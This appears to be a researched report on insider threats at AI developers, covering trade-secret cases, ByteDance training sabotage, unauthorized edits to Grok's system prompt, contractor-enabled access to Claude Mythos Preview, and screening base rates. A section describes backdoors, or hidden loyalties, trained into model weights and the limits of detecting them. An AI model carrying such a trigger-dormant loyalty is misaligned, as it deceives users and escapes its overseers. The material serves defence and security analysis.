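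The standard sentencing range was zero to six months. Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement, partly so he could look after his eight-year-old son. They said that Zhisuan was defunct, that he would never again hold a position of trust at a technology company, and that he might have to leave the United States. Chhabria thought a sentence without prison would not reflect the seriousness of the offence or deter others. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

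Two other engineers received longer terms. Anthony Levandowski downloaded thousands of files from Google's self-driving car project and later became an executive at Uber. He received 18 months in prison after a plea deal in which prosecutors dropped 32 other charges. The U.S. Department of Justice quotes the judge as calling the theft the biggest trade secret crime he had ever seen. Donald Trump pardoned Levandowski in January 2021. Chenguang Gong transferred more than 3,600 files from a research company in the Los Angeles area, including files on technology for detecting nuclear missile launches. He pleaded guilty to one count and received 46 months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

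Gong's sentence was almost four times as long as Ding's, although Ding had seven counts against him. The military nature of the technology in Gong's case may explain much of the gap, but the number of counts is a poor guide to how serious a court considers a theft. Levandowski's case shows that a departing employee can do this kind of damage with no foreign country involved.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

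Everything in this case beyond the charge, the plea and the court's rulings is so far an allegation or a defence claim.

OpenAI hired Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national and US permanent resident, as an engineer in July 2025. On 30 September 2026, its staff found an audio recorder hidden behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The company concluded that the recorder, whose contents were encrypted, had been installed about two days earlier. Camera footage showed Alfozan near the room on several earlier dates, although he was not authorized to take part in meetings there. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reports that OpenAI examined the device, identified the employee it thought responsible and referred the matter to the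 FBI.

EFE's *El saudí acusado de grabar reuniones de OpenAI afrontará juicio en enero* (2026) adds that the company later found a second device in his bag. The FBI's investigation led to his arrest on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him the same day. He had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October.

Prosecutors filed a fuller account on 18 October, when they asked the court to keep Alfozan in custody. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that his phone contained photographs of another concealed recorder and of electronic equipment in other meeting rooms. According to the filing, OpenAI executives had met government officials in the bugged room around the time the bug was installed. Prosecutors also said Alfozan had been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to join a new Saudi AI initiative. They said he agreed but wanted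 to wait until his OpenAI stock had vested.

Those messages could be part of an intelligence operation or an ordinary job offer from a country trying to build an AI industry. Someone who wanted such a job might record meetings to make himself more valuable to his next employer. The messages alone are not enough to determine which explanation, if either, is correct.

The next day, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused bail. Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that the Saudi consulate had offered to pay the full bond, an offer that Tse compared to "a complete blank check". Alfozan's lawyers said he would put up roughly $1 million, his entire wealth. Tse asked whether Alfozan would be risking anything if the consulate might pay him back.

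His lawyers had innocent explanations for some of the evidence. His wife had gone to Saudi Arabia because her permission to stay in the United States was running out, and he was about to start parental leave. He had travelled between the two countries 20 times in five years. The electronic devices in his home monitored heat, water use and the cat's litter box. None of this explains a recorder behind a television at OpenAI, but the burden is on the prosecution to prove that he put it there.

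### From an eavesdropping charge to a spy story

On 27 October, a grand jury indicted Alfozan for intercepting oral communications. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) notes that the indictment does not charge him with theft of trade secrets or economic espionage. The offence carries up to five years in prison, and prosecutors do not need to show that he took a trade secret or served a foreign state.

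Officials had used stronger language when they announced the arrest. The FBI's director called protecting such technology one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities, and the US attorney described the case as part of an effort against people who seek to steal American technology. Tom's Hardware presents the eavesdropping itself as proven in its headline.

Chhabria is also the trial judge in this case. At a hearing in early November, he questioned whether Alfozan should remain in custody unless the government disclosed evidence that might support a more serious charge, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). About a week before the next bail hearing, prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence of espionage, trade secret theft or work as a foreign agent on Alfozan's part, according to the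 *New York Times*, as cited in The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. On 20 November, Alfozan's lawyer argued that his client had no special or covert ties to the Saudi government and had given investigators access to his phone.

Three days later, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI during September. Many involved possible trade secrets. Prosecutors said he had sorted the files by date, renamed them by subject and used an AI tool to transcribe some of them, and that he appeared to have uploaded at least some to a cloud storage service. His phone held a photograph of what looked like the term sheet, marked confidential, for a "strategic partnership" between OpenAI and another company. According to the filing, he was in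 frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government during the same period.

If the recorder that staff found was installed only on about 28 September, it cannot have captured the meetings recorded throughout that month. Either the defendant used other devices or methods, the recorder was already in place earlier, or the filing's dates are wrong. On the prosecution's account, the photographs of a second recorder make it most likely that he used other devices or methods. In that case, OpenAI took up to a month to notice the recordings, not two days.

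At the hearing on 24 November, Tse ordered Alfozan's release. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said. Alfozan had to pay $500,000 of a $1 million bond, and three long-standing friends guaranteed the rest. He also had to wear a GPS ankle monitor, obey a curfew and stay in the Northern District of California. EFE reports that he was also barred from contacting OpenAI's employees.

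At the same hearing, prosecutor Nick Parker said investigators had found 540 recordings on one device, dozens of which captured meetings at OpenAI. He also said they had certainly found evidence of trade-secret material on the defendant's computer. Defence lawyer David Rizk predicted that most or all of the government's concerns would prove "illusory".

Parker's claim may be consistent with the earlier concession, because having a trade secret on a computer is only part of the offence. To convict Alfozan of theft, prosecutors would also need to prove the unauthorised taking and the intent the statute requires. For economic espionage, they would need to tie that intent or knowledge to the Saudi state. After the Ding ruling, messages from a different month might not be enough, especially before the same judge. Proof that Alfozan had sent a recording to an official would be much stronger. Tom's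 Hardware suggested in late November that investigators had yet to learn what he meant to do with the recordings and who would receive them.

On 25 November, prosecutors asked a judge to revoke his release, arguing that his ties to Saudi Arabia gave him a reason to flee. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reported that a court would hear the request on 3 December. His trial is set for 20 January 2027, but his lawyers plan to seek a delay.

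By late November, the allegations had not led to any theft or espionage charges. The public allegations concern conversations, transcripts and a photographed document, not access to model weights. But the conversations could still be valuable, because a rival could learn more from an hour of executives discussing which research had worked than from many ordinary documents.

### How the employers found out

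| | Linwei Ding, Google | Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access held | Confidential documents on AI hardware and software | Engineer's access to the company and its offices, but no authority to attend meetings in the bugged room |
| What was taken | Designs for chips, networking and supercomputer software | Allegedly, recordings of meetings and a photograph of a confidential document |
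| Suspected beneficiary | Himself and his Chinese company; espionage for the Chinese government not proven | Prosecutors point to Saudi contacts; he denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia |
| How it was discovered | Google detected a later upload, then learned of his investor pitch and searched old logs | Staff found a hidden recorder |
| Time to discovery | About 19 months from the first upload | About two days for the recorder; up to a month for the earlier recordings, if prosecutors are right |
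| Legal result | Guilty of seven counts of trade-secret theft; acquitted of espionage; one year in prison less a day; appeal pending | Charged with intercepting oral communications; not guilty plea; trial set for January 2027 |

In both cases, the decisive discovery came at least partly from something other than file monitoring. Google looked through its logs after hearing about a conference in Beijing, and OpenAI's staff found a device in a room. A purely digital security programme might have missed Alfozan's alleged recordings, because recording a conversation doesn't require opening a company file. Two cases are too few to show how insiders usually get caught, but they suggest that developers should make it easy for staff to report an undisclosed company or an odd device.

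### The insiders whom courts never see

For an insider's theft to end in a conviction, the employer must notice it, work out who did it and decide to tell the authorities. Prosecutors must then think the case strong and important enough to bring, and a court must find the insider guilty. A theft can go unpunished at any of these stages, so the number of convictions gives a minimum for the number of thefts but not a good estimate of the total.

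Court cases also give a skewed picture of how insiders behave. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that other cases show some of the same behaviour as Ding's, but "not quite as blatantly". Ding publicly sought investment for a company built around his employer's technology, which led Google to search his records. Google might not have caught an engineer who copied the same files and quietly gave them to one trusted contact.

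Suppose 20 engineers steal secrets. Ten advertise the stolen secrets to investors, and employers catch eight of them. The other ten keep quiet, and employers catch one. A researcher who studied the nine who were caught would conclude that almost 90% of thieves advertise, when only half do. Security rules based on those nine would reliably catch careless thieves but often miss the people a capable intelligence service would prefer to recruit.

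Whether a case reaches court also depends on whether the employer reports it. A company may not want customers and investors to know that it lost its secrets, or may not want to discuss them in court. Ding's jurors, for example, had to consider more than 100 Google documents. Dismissing the employee quietly, with a signed promise to delete everything, is cheaper and less embarrassing. After Ding's arrest, an FBI official said that the bureau can speed up priority investigations when it already has a relationship with the company, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Large companies with experienced security teams are more likely to have such relationships than start-ups, so court records may understate theft from smaller developers.

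Prosecutors' priorities add another bias. Law360's *USA v. Ding* reports that in April 2025 Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that the government would not have brought Ding's case if it had involved a different country. The Justice Department's earlier China Initiative, which ended in 2022, included a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin. If investigators look harder at people connected to one country, they will find more cases among them, even if people connected to other countries steal just as often. Defendants' nationality is therefore weak evidence about which employees pose a risk.

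Court records also arrive late. Ding began copying files in May 2022 and was sentenced in September 2026. His case is good evidence about Google's security in 2022 and 2023, but much weaker evidence about the controls that developers have now. Alfozan's case is more recent, but prosecutors have not proved the facts that would be most useful to a security team, including who was meant to hear the recordings.

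## Company reports of sabotage, tampering and misused access

Employers can deal with an insider without going to court, which leaves the public with only company statements and press reports. Three such incidents are documented well enough to follow step by step: an intern's interference with model training at ByteDance, two unapproved edits to the instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok, and a contract worker's part in the unauthorised use of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. These accounts lack the sworn evidence of a trial, so it matters whether the source is a company admitting a failure, a named executive defending his employer, or an unnamed person.

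### An intern at ByteDance

On 19 October 2024, TikTok's owner ByteDance confirmed that an intern had maliciously interfered with model training that summer, TechNode (2024) reported. The company had dismissed him in August, two months before the incident became public. Its confirmation came a day after a report of a security lapse in its AI department circulated on the Chinese messaging app WeChat.

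The intern was a doctoral student on the commercialisation technology team. According to Chen in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*, that team handles ByteDance's advertising technology. The company stressed that he had never worked in its AI Lab, presumably to reassure people that he had not been near its main research. Quinn, in *ByteDance Sacks Intern After AI Interference*, reports that he was apparently motivated by discontent with how the company allocated its resources. If so, he was a self-motivated insider with a grievance.

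ByteDance denied that the interference had affected its online services or any other commercial project. It also said a rumour that the sabotage had hit more than 8,000 GPUs and cost millions of dollars was exaggerated. Other rumours were that the intern had stolen thousands of GPUs and gone to jail. According to Futurism, the company said it had reported him to an industry body and left his university to deal with him.

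A loss in the millions of dollars is conceivable. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, a cluster of 8,000 GPUs costs $384,000 a day, so a saboteur would have to spoil about 26 days of work to waste $10 million. This could happen if nobody realised that the failures were deliberate, and a saboteur would have some cover because training runs also fail for innocent reasons.

The evidence for the interference is good, because ByteDance had nothing to gain from inventing a saboteur on its staff. Its denial of serious damage is much weaker evidence, since any company would want to play the damage down. The rumours are weaker still. Some anonymous commenters under ByteDance's statement disputed its account, but readers could not tell whether they knew anything. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern* (Rogelberg, 2024) nevertheless presents damage of $10 million as a fact in its headline.

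ByteDance later sued the former intern for damages. The claim only repeats the company's account, but a judgment would be better evidence than the rumours or the statement, because ByteDance would have to put a figure on its loss and defend it.

### Two edits to Grok's instructions

Before a chatbot answers a user, it processes standing instructions called the system prompt. The developer writes these in ordinary language and can change them in minutes, without retraining the model.

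In February 2025, days after xAI released Grok 3, an X user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of Grok's system prompt. According to VentureBeat, the prompt included the instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Musk owns xAI, and Grok had been telling some users that he spread lies.

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the edit on X. He said an employee had made it, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet fully absorbed xAI's culture (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He also said Musk had not been involved, and that the company reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out. In his view, the system was working as it should because xAI let users see the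 prompt.

Users did catch the problem, which supports his point about openness, but only after the edit had gone live. It went live because one person could change Grok's public responses without anyone else's approval.

Three months later, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone again changed the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. Grok then began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in answer to unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog and another about a baseball player's salary. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) credits Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at the *New York Times*, with documenting the behaviour first.

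The replies stopped within a few hours, and someone deleted many of them. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before it blamed an "unauthorized modification", according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The company said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke its internal policies.

The company announced three measures:

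- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change.
- It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without a review.
- It would set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed.

xAI already had a review process in May, and whoever made the edit got around it, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes. The company did not name the person, nor did it explain how they came to have such access or why nobody noticed at first, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. Without those answers, outsiders cannot judge whether the new checks would have stopped the edit.

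Publication is the most useful of the three measures because it lets outsiders compare successive versions of the prompt. But it covers only the prompt. The Decoder cites tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as leading sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. xAI may have adjusted the model by further training. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone called for openness about controls other than the prompt as well.

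Babuschkin gave his account of the February edit under his own name and was in a position to know, but he was also defending his company and its owner. The employee he blamed is unnamed, so the public has only one side. For the May edit, there is only an unsigned company statement that identifies nobody. The edits almost certainly happened, because users saw the first in the prompt itself and the effects of the second in Grok's replies. However, xAI's word is the only public evidence that individuals made them without approval.

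Sceptics have some reason to doubt xAI's account. The February edit protected Musk, and the May edit pushed a theme he had often promoted. In July 2025 xAI openly instructed Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased, and users objected to a rightward tilt (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). That change was not an insider incident, because the company made it. An almost identical instruction can be tampering or company policy depending on who approved it, and a published prompt does not show who did.

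### Why a prompt edit resembles a rewritten clause

The Grok edits are the closest documented parallel, inside a developer, to someone quietly rewriting a policy text. Someone making this kind of edit doesn't need special tools or have to steal anything. They change a few words of plain English in a document that governs many later decisions, and the edited text shows no obvious sign of tampering.

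The parallel is weaker on authorisation and motive. xAI says that nobody approved the edits, whereas an official who changes "any security incident" to "any material security incident" may have been asked to redraft that clause. Covert capture also requires a hidden interest, and there is no public evidence that either editor at xAI was serving an outsider. According to Babuschkin, the first editor thought the change would help.

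The most important difference is how quickly people notice. Grok's users found the May edit within hours because it was so clumsy that Grok answered a question about a dog by discussing South Africa. An instruction that applied only to questions about South African politics might have lasted for weeks. A weakened reporting rule is even harder to notice, because the only sign of it is that some reports never arrive. A government office therefore needs a record of who changed each clause and who approved the change more than xAI does, since the public is much less likely to catch the office's mistake.

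### A contractor's access to Claude Mythos Preview

On 22 April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview through an outside vendor's systems. The model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, so Anthropic had shared it only with selected organisations. Anthropic had so far detected no breach beyond the vendor's systems and no compromise of its own, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*.

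The report was Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published the day before. It said that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents and one person who asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the source also provided screenshots and a live demonstration.

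The source, a participant, had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models and had permission to use some of them for that purpose, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*. The group combined this access with an educated guess about where the new model was, based on leaked information from another company about earlier models. Its members said they wanted to play with unreleased models, not to cause havoc. They gave the model harmless tasks such as building simple websites, partly so that Anthropic would not notice them.

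Only the contract worker was an insider. The worker was authorized to access models for evaluation, and that access helped a group of hobbyists use a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. There is no report that anyone copied the weights, so Anthropic could still end the group's access.

On 23 April, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) repeated Bloomberg's report that a group of users had access to the model. On 28 April, the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's bulletin *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026) said that Anthropic had reported revoking the group's access and having no other concerns about access controls. The bulletin puts the number of people at three, citing open-source reporting.

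The group's access is well established, since a reporter saw it demonstrated and it was then revoked. The group's claim to have avoided cybersecurity prompts is less well supported, because it comes from someone with an obvious interest in making it. Anthropic could presumably check that claim against its logs. The claim that the group could also use many other unreleased Anthropic models rests on one anonymous source and fits poorly with Anthropic's report that it had no other concerns.

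David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because Anthropic had given the model to about 40 companies, where he thought thousands of people probably had access. Simple arithmetic supports him, since if 3,000 people could use a model and one in a thousand would let in a friend, one would expect about three leaks. Lindner also said that if a random forum had got in, China must already have done so, but this does not follow. The forum had a contract worker among its members, and its success is no evidence that anyone else found an equally helpful one. A Chinese intelligence service may well have tried.

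### Loyalties trained into a model

An insider with access to training could train an instruction into a model's weights. This would be harder to find than any of the above, because no one could find it by reading the weights, whereas people can read an instruction added to the prompt. A model with such a hidden loyalty would behave normally almost all the time, but in chosen circumstances it would favour a particular person, company or government, for example by giving slanted advice or leaving a flaw in code it writes for a rival.

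The best evidence on detection comes from TrojAI, a research programme that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, started in 2020. It studied backdoors, behaviour that stays dormant in normal testing until a trigger appears in the input. A hidden loyalty would be a backdoor with a beneficiary. In its final report, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, describe two main ways to look for one in a finished model:

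- **Weight analysis** looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models, when the tester has other models to compare against. In large ones the traces become too faint to stand out.
- **Trigger inversion** works backwards to find an input that sets off the bad behaviour. It needs far more computing power, but was arguably the more successful method in the programme's competitions.

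Neither method solves the problem for large language models. The number of possible inputs is enormous, and the trigger could be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation rather than a fixed phrase. Reese and colleagues call these models a "security crisis" for that reason. Even when testers find a backdoor, they cannot yet remove it and be sure the model is clean.

Finding a trojan in a model would not prove that an insider had planted it. Models also pick up what the TrojAI programme calls natural trojans, which are false shortcuts learned from training data, such as always associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these much like planted ones. To tell sabotage from accident, a developer would need records of who changed the training data and when. Developers are better placed to examine training than TrojAI's researchers, who concentrated on finished models because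 many organisations use models trained by others and never see how the training was done.

None of the three examples above is a known case of hidden loyalty in a deployed model. ByteDance says its intern disrupted training, which is different from teaching a model to serve someone. The Grok edits were readable text. TrojAI planted backdoors in test models so that researchers could try to find them, and its results show that the technique works, but not that anyone has used it on a commercial product. The lack of a known case is not very reassuring, because detection methods are poor for the models that matter most.

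### Why companies say little, and what they must report

People the companies did not control made all three incidents public: people who posted on WeChat, users of X, and a participant who talked to Bloomberg. In each case the company made its statement afterwards. ByteDance had known about its intern for at least two months. Incidents that leave no trace outside the company are probably missing from the public record, and these would include most sabotage of training.

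Companies often have good reason not to disclose an incident, including the same commercial reasons that keep some thefts out of court. Disclosure may also help imitators, and anyone the company wrongly accuses may sue. Early on, the company may not know whether the incident was malicious or a mistake.

The law gives developers little added reason to report such incidents. California's SB 53 requires some incident reports, and the Cybersecurity Integration Center's bulletin lists a channel for them. But as enacted in 2025, the law covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes to them, only if death or bodily injury results. The Grok edits changed a prompt, not weights, and nobody has reported that the Mythos group's use of a model hurt anyone. A developer could reasonably conclude that it did not have to report either kind of incident. The bulletin cites a Reuters story for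 its account of how the Mythos users got in.

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice accept a wider duty to tell the AI Office about serious cybersecurity breaches, including the exfiltration of weights. It is less clear that an unapproved edit to a prompt, or an intern ruining a training run, would count. Reports under either regime go to officials, who need not publish them.

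## How common insider cases are, and how well screening finds them

Court records and company statements describe individual insiders, but they are not enough to estimate how common insiders are. A developer that wants to screen its staff needs the base rate, the share of all staff who are malicious insiders. None of the main collections of insider cases samples AI developers, so any estimate has to rely on data from other fields.

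### Counts from other fields

Carnegie Mellon University's CERT programme has collected insider cases since 2001. By 2021 it had more than 3,000, according to Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021) in the *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*. All are publicly disclosed cases in which a court convicted the insider or found them liable. They include theft of intellectual property, sabotage, fraud, espionage and unintentional harm.

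CERT's *Appendix D. Insider Threat Database Structure* describes an earlier version with just over 700 cases, all from US organisations and with a guilty finding in a US court. The later version also includes civil cases, so the database's growth is poor evidence that insider crime has risen. Researchers can use the database to study the stresses insiders were under and how they moved data out, but it can't provide a base rate because it contains only insiders.

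In its 2013 Insider Data Collection Study, the British government's security agency NPSA, then called CPNI, reviewed cases from the UK and abroad to learn how they happened and what could have prevented them. CPNI's *Reducing Insider Risk* gives the agency's older, narrower definition of an insider, which covers both people who take a job in order to do harm and people who turn against their employer later. NPSA's *Understanding insider threats* draws on the study to warn about employees who joined without malicious intent but whose loyalties later changed. Even a thorough check before hiring cannot find an intention that the applicant does not yet have.

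The US Defense Department's personnel security research centre, PERSEREC, tracks Americans who spied against their country. Its 2002 report drew on unclassified sources about 150 people. *Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947-2015* (Herbig, 2017) puts the total at 209, or about three a year. Volunteers far outnumbered people whom a foreign intelligence service had approached first. The total includes only publicly known spies, and calculating a base rate would also require the number of Americans with access to secrets.

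Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* has a much broader sample of more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries between October 2024 and November 2025. The data came from almost a hundred contributors, including insurers, police forces and forensic firms. Verizon counts an event as a breach only if data definitely reached an unauthorised party, so the count excludes sabotage that exposes no data, such as an intern ruining a training run.

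Internal actors appeared in 12% of these breaches, but many of them had only made a mistake, such as sending a file to the wrong person. Deliberate misuse of access accounted for 766 breaches, or about 3.4%. Verizon lists convenience as a motive in 60% of those, as when an employee emails company data home to keep working, and espionage in 4%. If that 4% holds for all 766, insiders spied in about 31 cases, or roughly one breach in 700.

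The internal share fell from 18% the year before, but this may be due to a change in data collection rather than in staff behaviour. Verizon had improved its bulk collection of data on large extortion and espionage campaigns, which mostly involve outsiders. If insiders caused 900 breaches in both years and the total rose from 5,000 to 7,500, their share would fall from 18% to 12%. Verizon warns that changes in its contributors affect the misuse figures.

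### Why surveys give such high numbers

Gardner and colleagues cite a Ponemon Institute survey in which 60% of organisations reported at least 20 insider incidents a year. CERT has collected 3,000 cases over two decades, or about 150 a year. Eight organisations with 20 incidents each would therefore have more in a year than CERT has typically added from all sources. The survey must be counting much milder events, which nobody had to prove in court.

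Surveys by companies that sell security products deserve particular suspicion. Deep Secure's *What is the Price of Employee Loyalty* (2019) reports a poll of 1,500 British office workers and, next to its description of the method, advertises a product to "mitigate the insider threat". ITPro's *More than half of UK employees admit to stealing corporate data* relays the poll's results, in which 59% admitted to taking company information from a network or device, 47% had supplied company data to a third party, and 45% would consider selling it.

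Supplying company data to a third party can be ordinary work, as when a salesperson emails a price list to a customer or an accountant sends figures to the auditors. Someone who takes a laptop home to finish a presentation has arguably taken information from the company, but the word "stealing" comes from the headline. The 45% were considering a hypothetical offer in an anonymous poll, which has no consequences for them, and most people will never get a real offer.

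Even surveys with respectable partners can count suspected insider cases together with known ones. Carnegie Mellon and the US Secret Service helped run a 2017 survey, sponsored by the security company Forcepoint, that attributed 20% of electronic crimes to insiders. That figure includes cases in which respondents only suspected an insider.

### What carries over to AI developers

The behaviour in these collections probably carries over to AI organisations better than the rates do. Verizon finds that financially motivated insiders often take data to a new employer or use it to start a competing business, which is close to what Linwei Ding did at Google. Engineers at AI developers also fall into debt, resent their managers and change their minds about their employer, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to act entirely differently from other employees when they do.

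Attempted theft may be more common at frontier developers than at ordinary companies, because few employers hold secrets as valuable or attract as much interest from foreign intelligence services. Closer monitoring might lower the rate. The case collections are not enough to determine how large either effect is. Verizon's 3.4% is a share of breaches, so it doesn't measure the share of a developer's staff who are disloyal.

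The gap is even wider for government AI offices. CERT's main categories are theft, sabotage, fraud, misuse of access, accidents, espionage and workplace violence. An official who rewrites a clause for an undisclosed client might fall under fraud or misuse if a court found against him. But if nobody discovers the client, he appears in these statistics as an employee who did nothing wrong.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

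Screening is difficult when few of the people screened are insider threats, even with a fairly good test. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates this with the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while someone answers questions. An examiner then uses the recordings to judge whether the person is lying.

In the hypothetical example, ten of 10,000 government employees are spies, and the test has an "accuracy index" of 0.90, meaning a randomly chosen spy has a 90% chance of giving a more suspicious result than a randomly chosen loyal employee. The agency must still decide how suspicious a result has to be before someone fails.

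| | Sensitive threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that a person who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Chance that a person who passes is a spy | 1 in 4,197 | 1 in 1,245 |

The first four rows come from the National Research Council, and the last two are calculated from them by division. At the sensitive threshold, the test catches 80% of the spies, but only eight of the 1,606 people who fail are spies.

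Bayes' rule gives the same answer from the underlying rates. A spy fails with probability 0.8, a loyal employee fails with probability 0.16 (1,598 out of 9,990), and one employee in 1,000 is a spy. So:

P(spy | fails) = (0.8 × 0.001) ÷ (0.8 × 0.001 + 0.16 × 0.999) ≈ 0.005

Before the test, the odds that a given employee is a spy are 1 to 999. A spy is five times as likely to fail as a loyal employee (0.8 ÷ 0.16), so failing multiplies the odds by five, making them 5 to 999, or about 1 to 200. An employee who fails is still almost certainly loyal, because so few employees are spies in the first place.

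The strict threshold has a much higher multiplier, about 51, because only 0.4% of loyal employees fail. Someone who fails has about a one in 20 chance of being a spy. But eight of the ten spies pass, so passing only lowers an employee's chance of being a spy from one in 1,000 to about one in 1,250.

This failure doesn't show up in the test's overall accuracy. At the strict threshold, the test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but an agency could classify 99.9% correctly by testing nobody and declaring everyone loyal.

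For spies to make up even half of the people who fail, the test would have to catch eight out of ten spies while wrongly failing no more than eight loyal employees. That is a false alarm rate of 0.08%, about 1/200 of the rate at the sensitive threshold. The National Research Council concluded that the polygraph is not accurate enough to justify relying on it to screen federal employees.

### The real polygraph is probably worse

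The example uses a favorable estimate of the polygraph's accuracy. The National Research Council based its estimates on 57 studies, all of specific incidents, typically mock crimes. A question about a specific incident, such as "Did you take the file home yesterday?", has a clear answer. Screening requires broader questions, such as "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?", and an honest employee may not be sure what counts. A trained spy might also learn to control the responses the machine measures.

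Doctors follow a positive result on an unreliable screening test with a better test. The National Research Council found no such follow-up for the polygraph. Repeating the polygraph would help if its errors were independent. In that case, of the 1,606 people who failed at the sensitive threshold, about six spies and 256 loyal employees would fail again, so roughly one in 41 would be a spy. But an employee who failed because polygraphs make him anxious will probably be anxious the second time too.

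The National Research Council thought screening could still deter spies, discourage risky applicants and prompt confessions. These benefits depend on people believing that the test works, whether or not it does. This belief is dangerous among managers, who may relax other safeguards because everyone has passed.

If a developer with 5,000 staff, one of them a spy, used the sensitive threshold, it would have an 80% chance of flagging the spy but would also put about 800 loyal employees under suspicion. A government AI office with 200 staff and a base rate of one spy per 1,000 employees would probably have no spy, but about 32 people would fail.

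An employer's response to a weak signal should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. A 0.5% chance of espionage is far too low to justify dismissing someone, but it may well justify checking that person's download logs, since the check takes little effort and a missed theft could be very harmful. The National Research Council similarly advises using a failed polygraph, if at all, only as a reason to investigate further.

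The same arithmetic applies to background checks. One of Verizon's contributors found that about one employee in 500, across almost 270,000 work computers, had used a company device to view highly compromising material, such as extremist content. Such people may be easier to blackmail. A developer with 5,000 staff would expect to have about ten of them, but probably nobody is blackmailing any of them, so identifying them would not mean it had found ten insiders. It would still have good reason to deal with the material and perhaps to limit their access.

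### Software that flags unusual behaviour

Detection software usually first learns the normal behavior of an employee or team, such as when people log in, which files they open and how much they download. It then scores departures from that pattern and alerts a security analyst when the score is high enough. Unlike a polygraph, it can repeat the test every day, which creates more chances for false alarms.

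A developer with 5,000 staff who each work 250 days a year has 1.25 million employee-days to monitor. If its monitoring software flags one innocent day in 1,000, analysts will receive about 1,250 false alerts a year. If one thief copies files on ten days and the software flags eight of them, fewer than 1% of the year's alerts will be real.

Grouping the alerts by person should help a lot. Under these assumptions, an innocent employee gets one false alert every four years on average, so someone with eight in a few months would stand out. But this holds only if false alerts fall evenly across the staff, and they probably don't. Verizon's contributors consistently find that a small group of people commits a large share of policy violations, often by accident. The thief would be harder to distinguish from these habitual rule-breakers.

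Staff use of AI tools has made deliberate theft harder to pick out. Verizon found that using unauthorised AI services had become the third most common non-malicious insider action in its data on attempted leaks, and that staff sent source code to outside AI models more often than any other material. An engineer who pastes code into an unapproved chatbot to fix a bug can trigger a very similar alert to one who is stealing the code, though the two cases call for quite different responses.

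Researchers often test detection software on synthetic data because employers rarely share records of their staff's behaviour. CERT's test dataset contains computer logs from an imaginary company, with invented insiders among its staff. Gardner and colleagues write that sensitivity or doubts about validity tend to limit methods such as synthetic generation, and they consider real incidents one of the most dependable sources.

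Test results call for caution partly because test data may contain a far higher share of insiders than a workplace does. Suppose a detector flags 90% of insiders and 1% of innocent employees. In a dataset where 5% of the staff are insiders, 83% of the people it flags are insiders. At a company where one employee in 1,000 is an insider, only 8% are. A paper that correctly reports the 83% figure for its dataset can therefore badly mislead readers about how reliable the detector's flags would be in a workplace.

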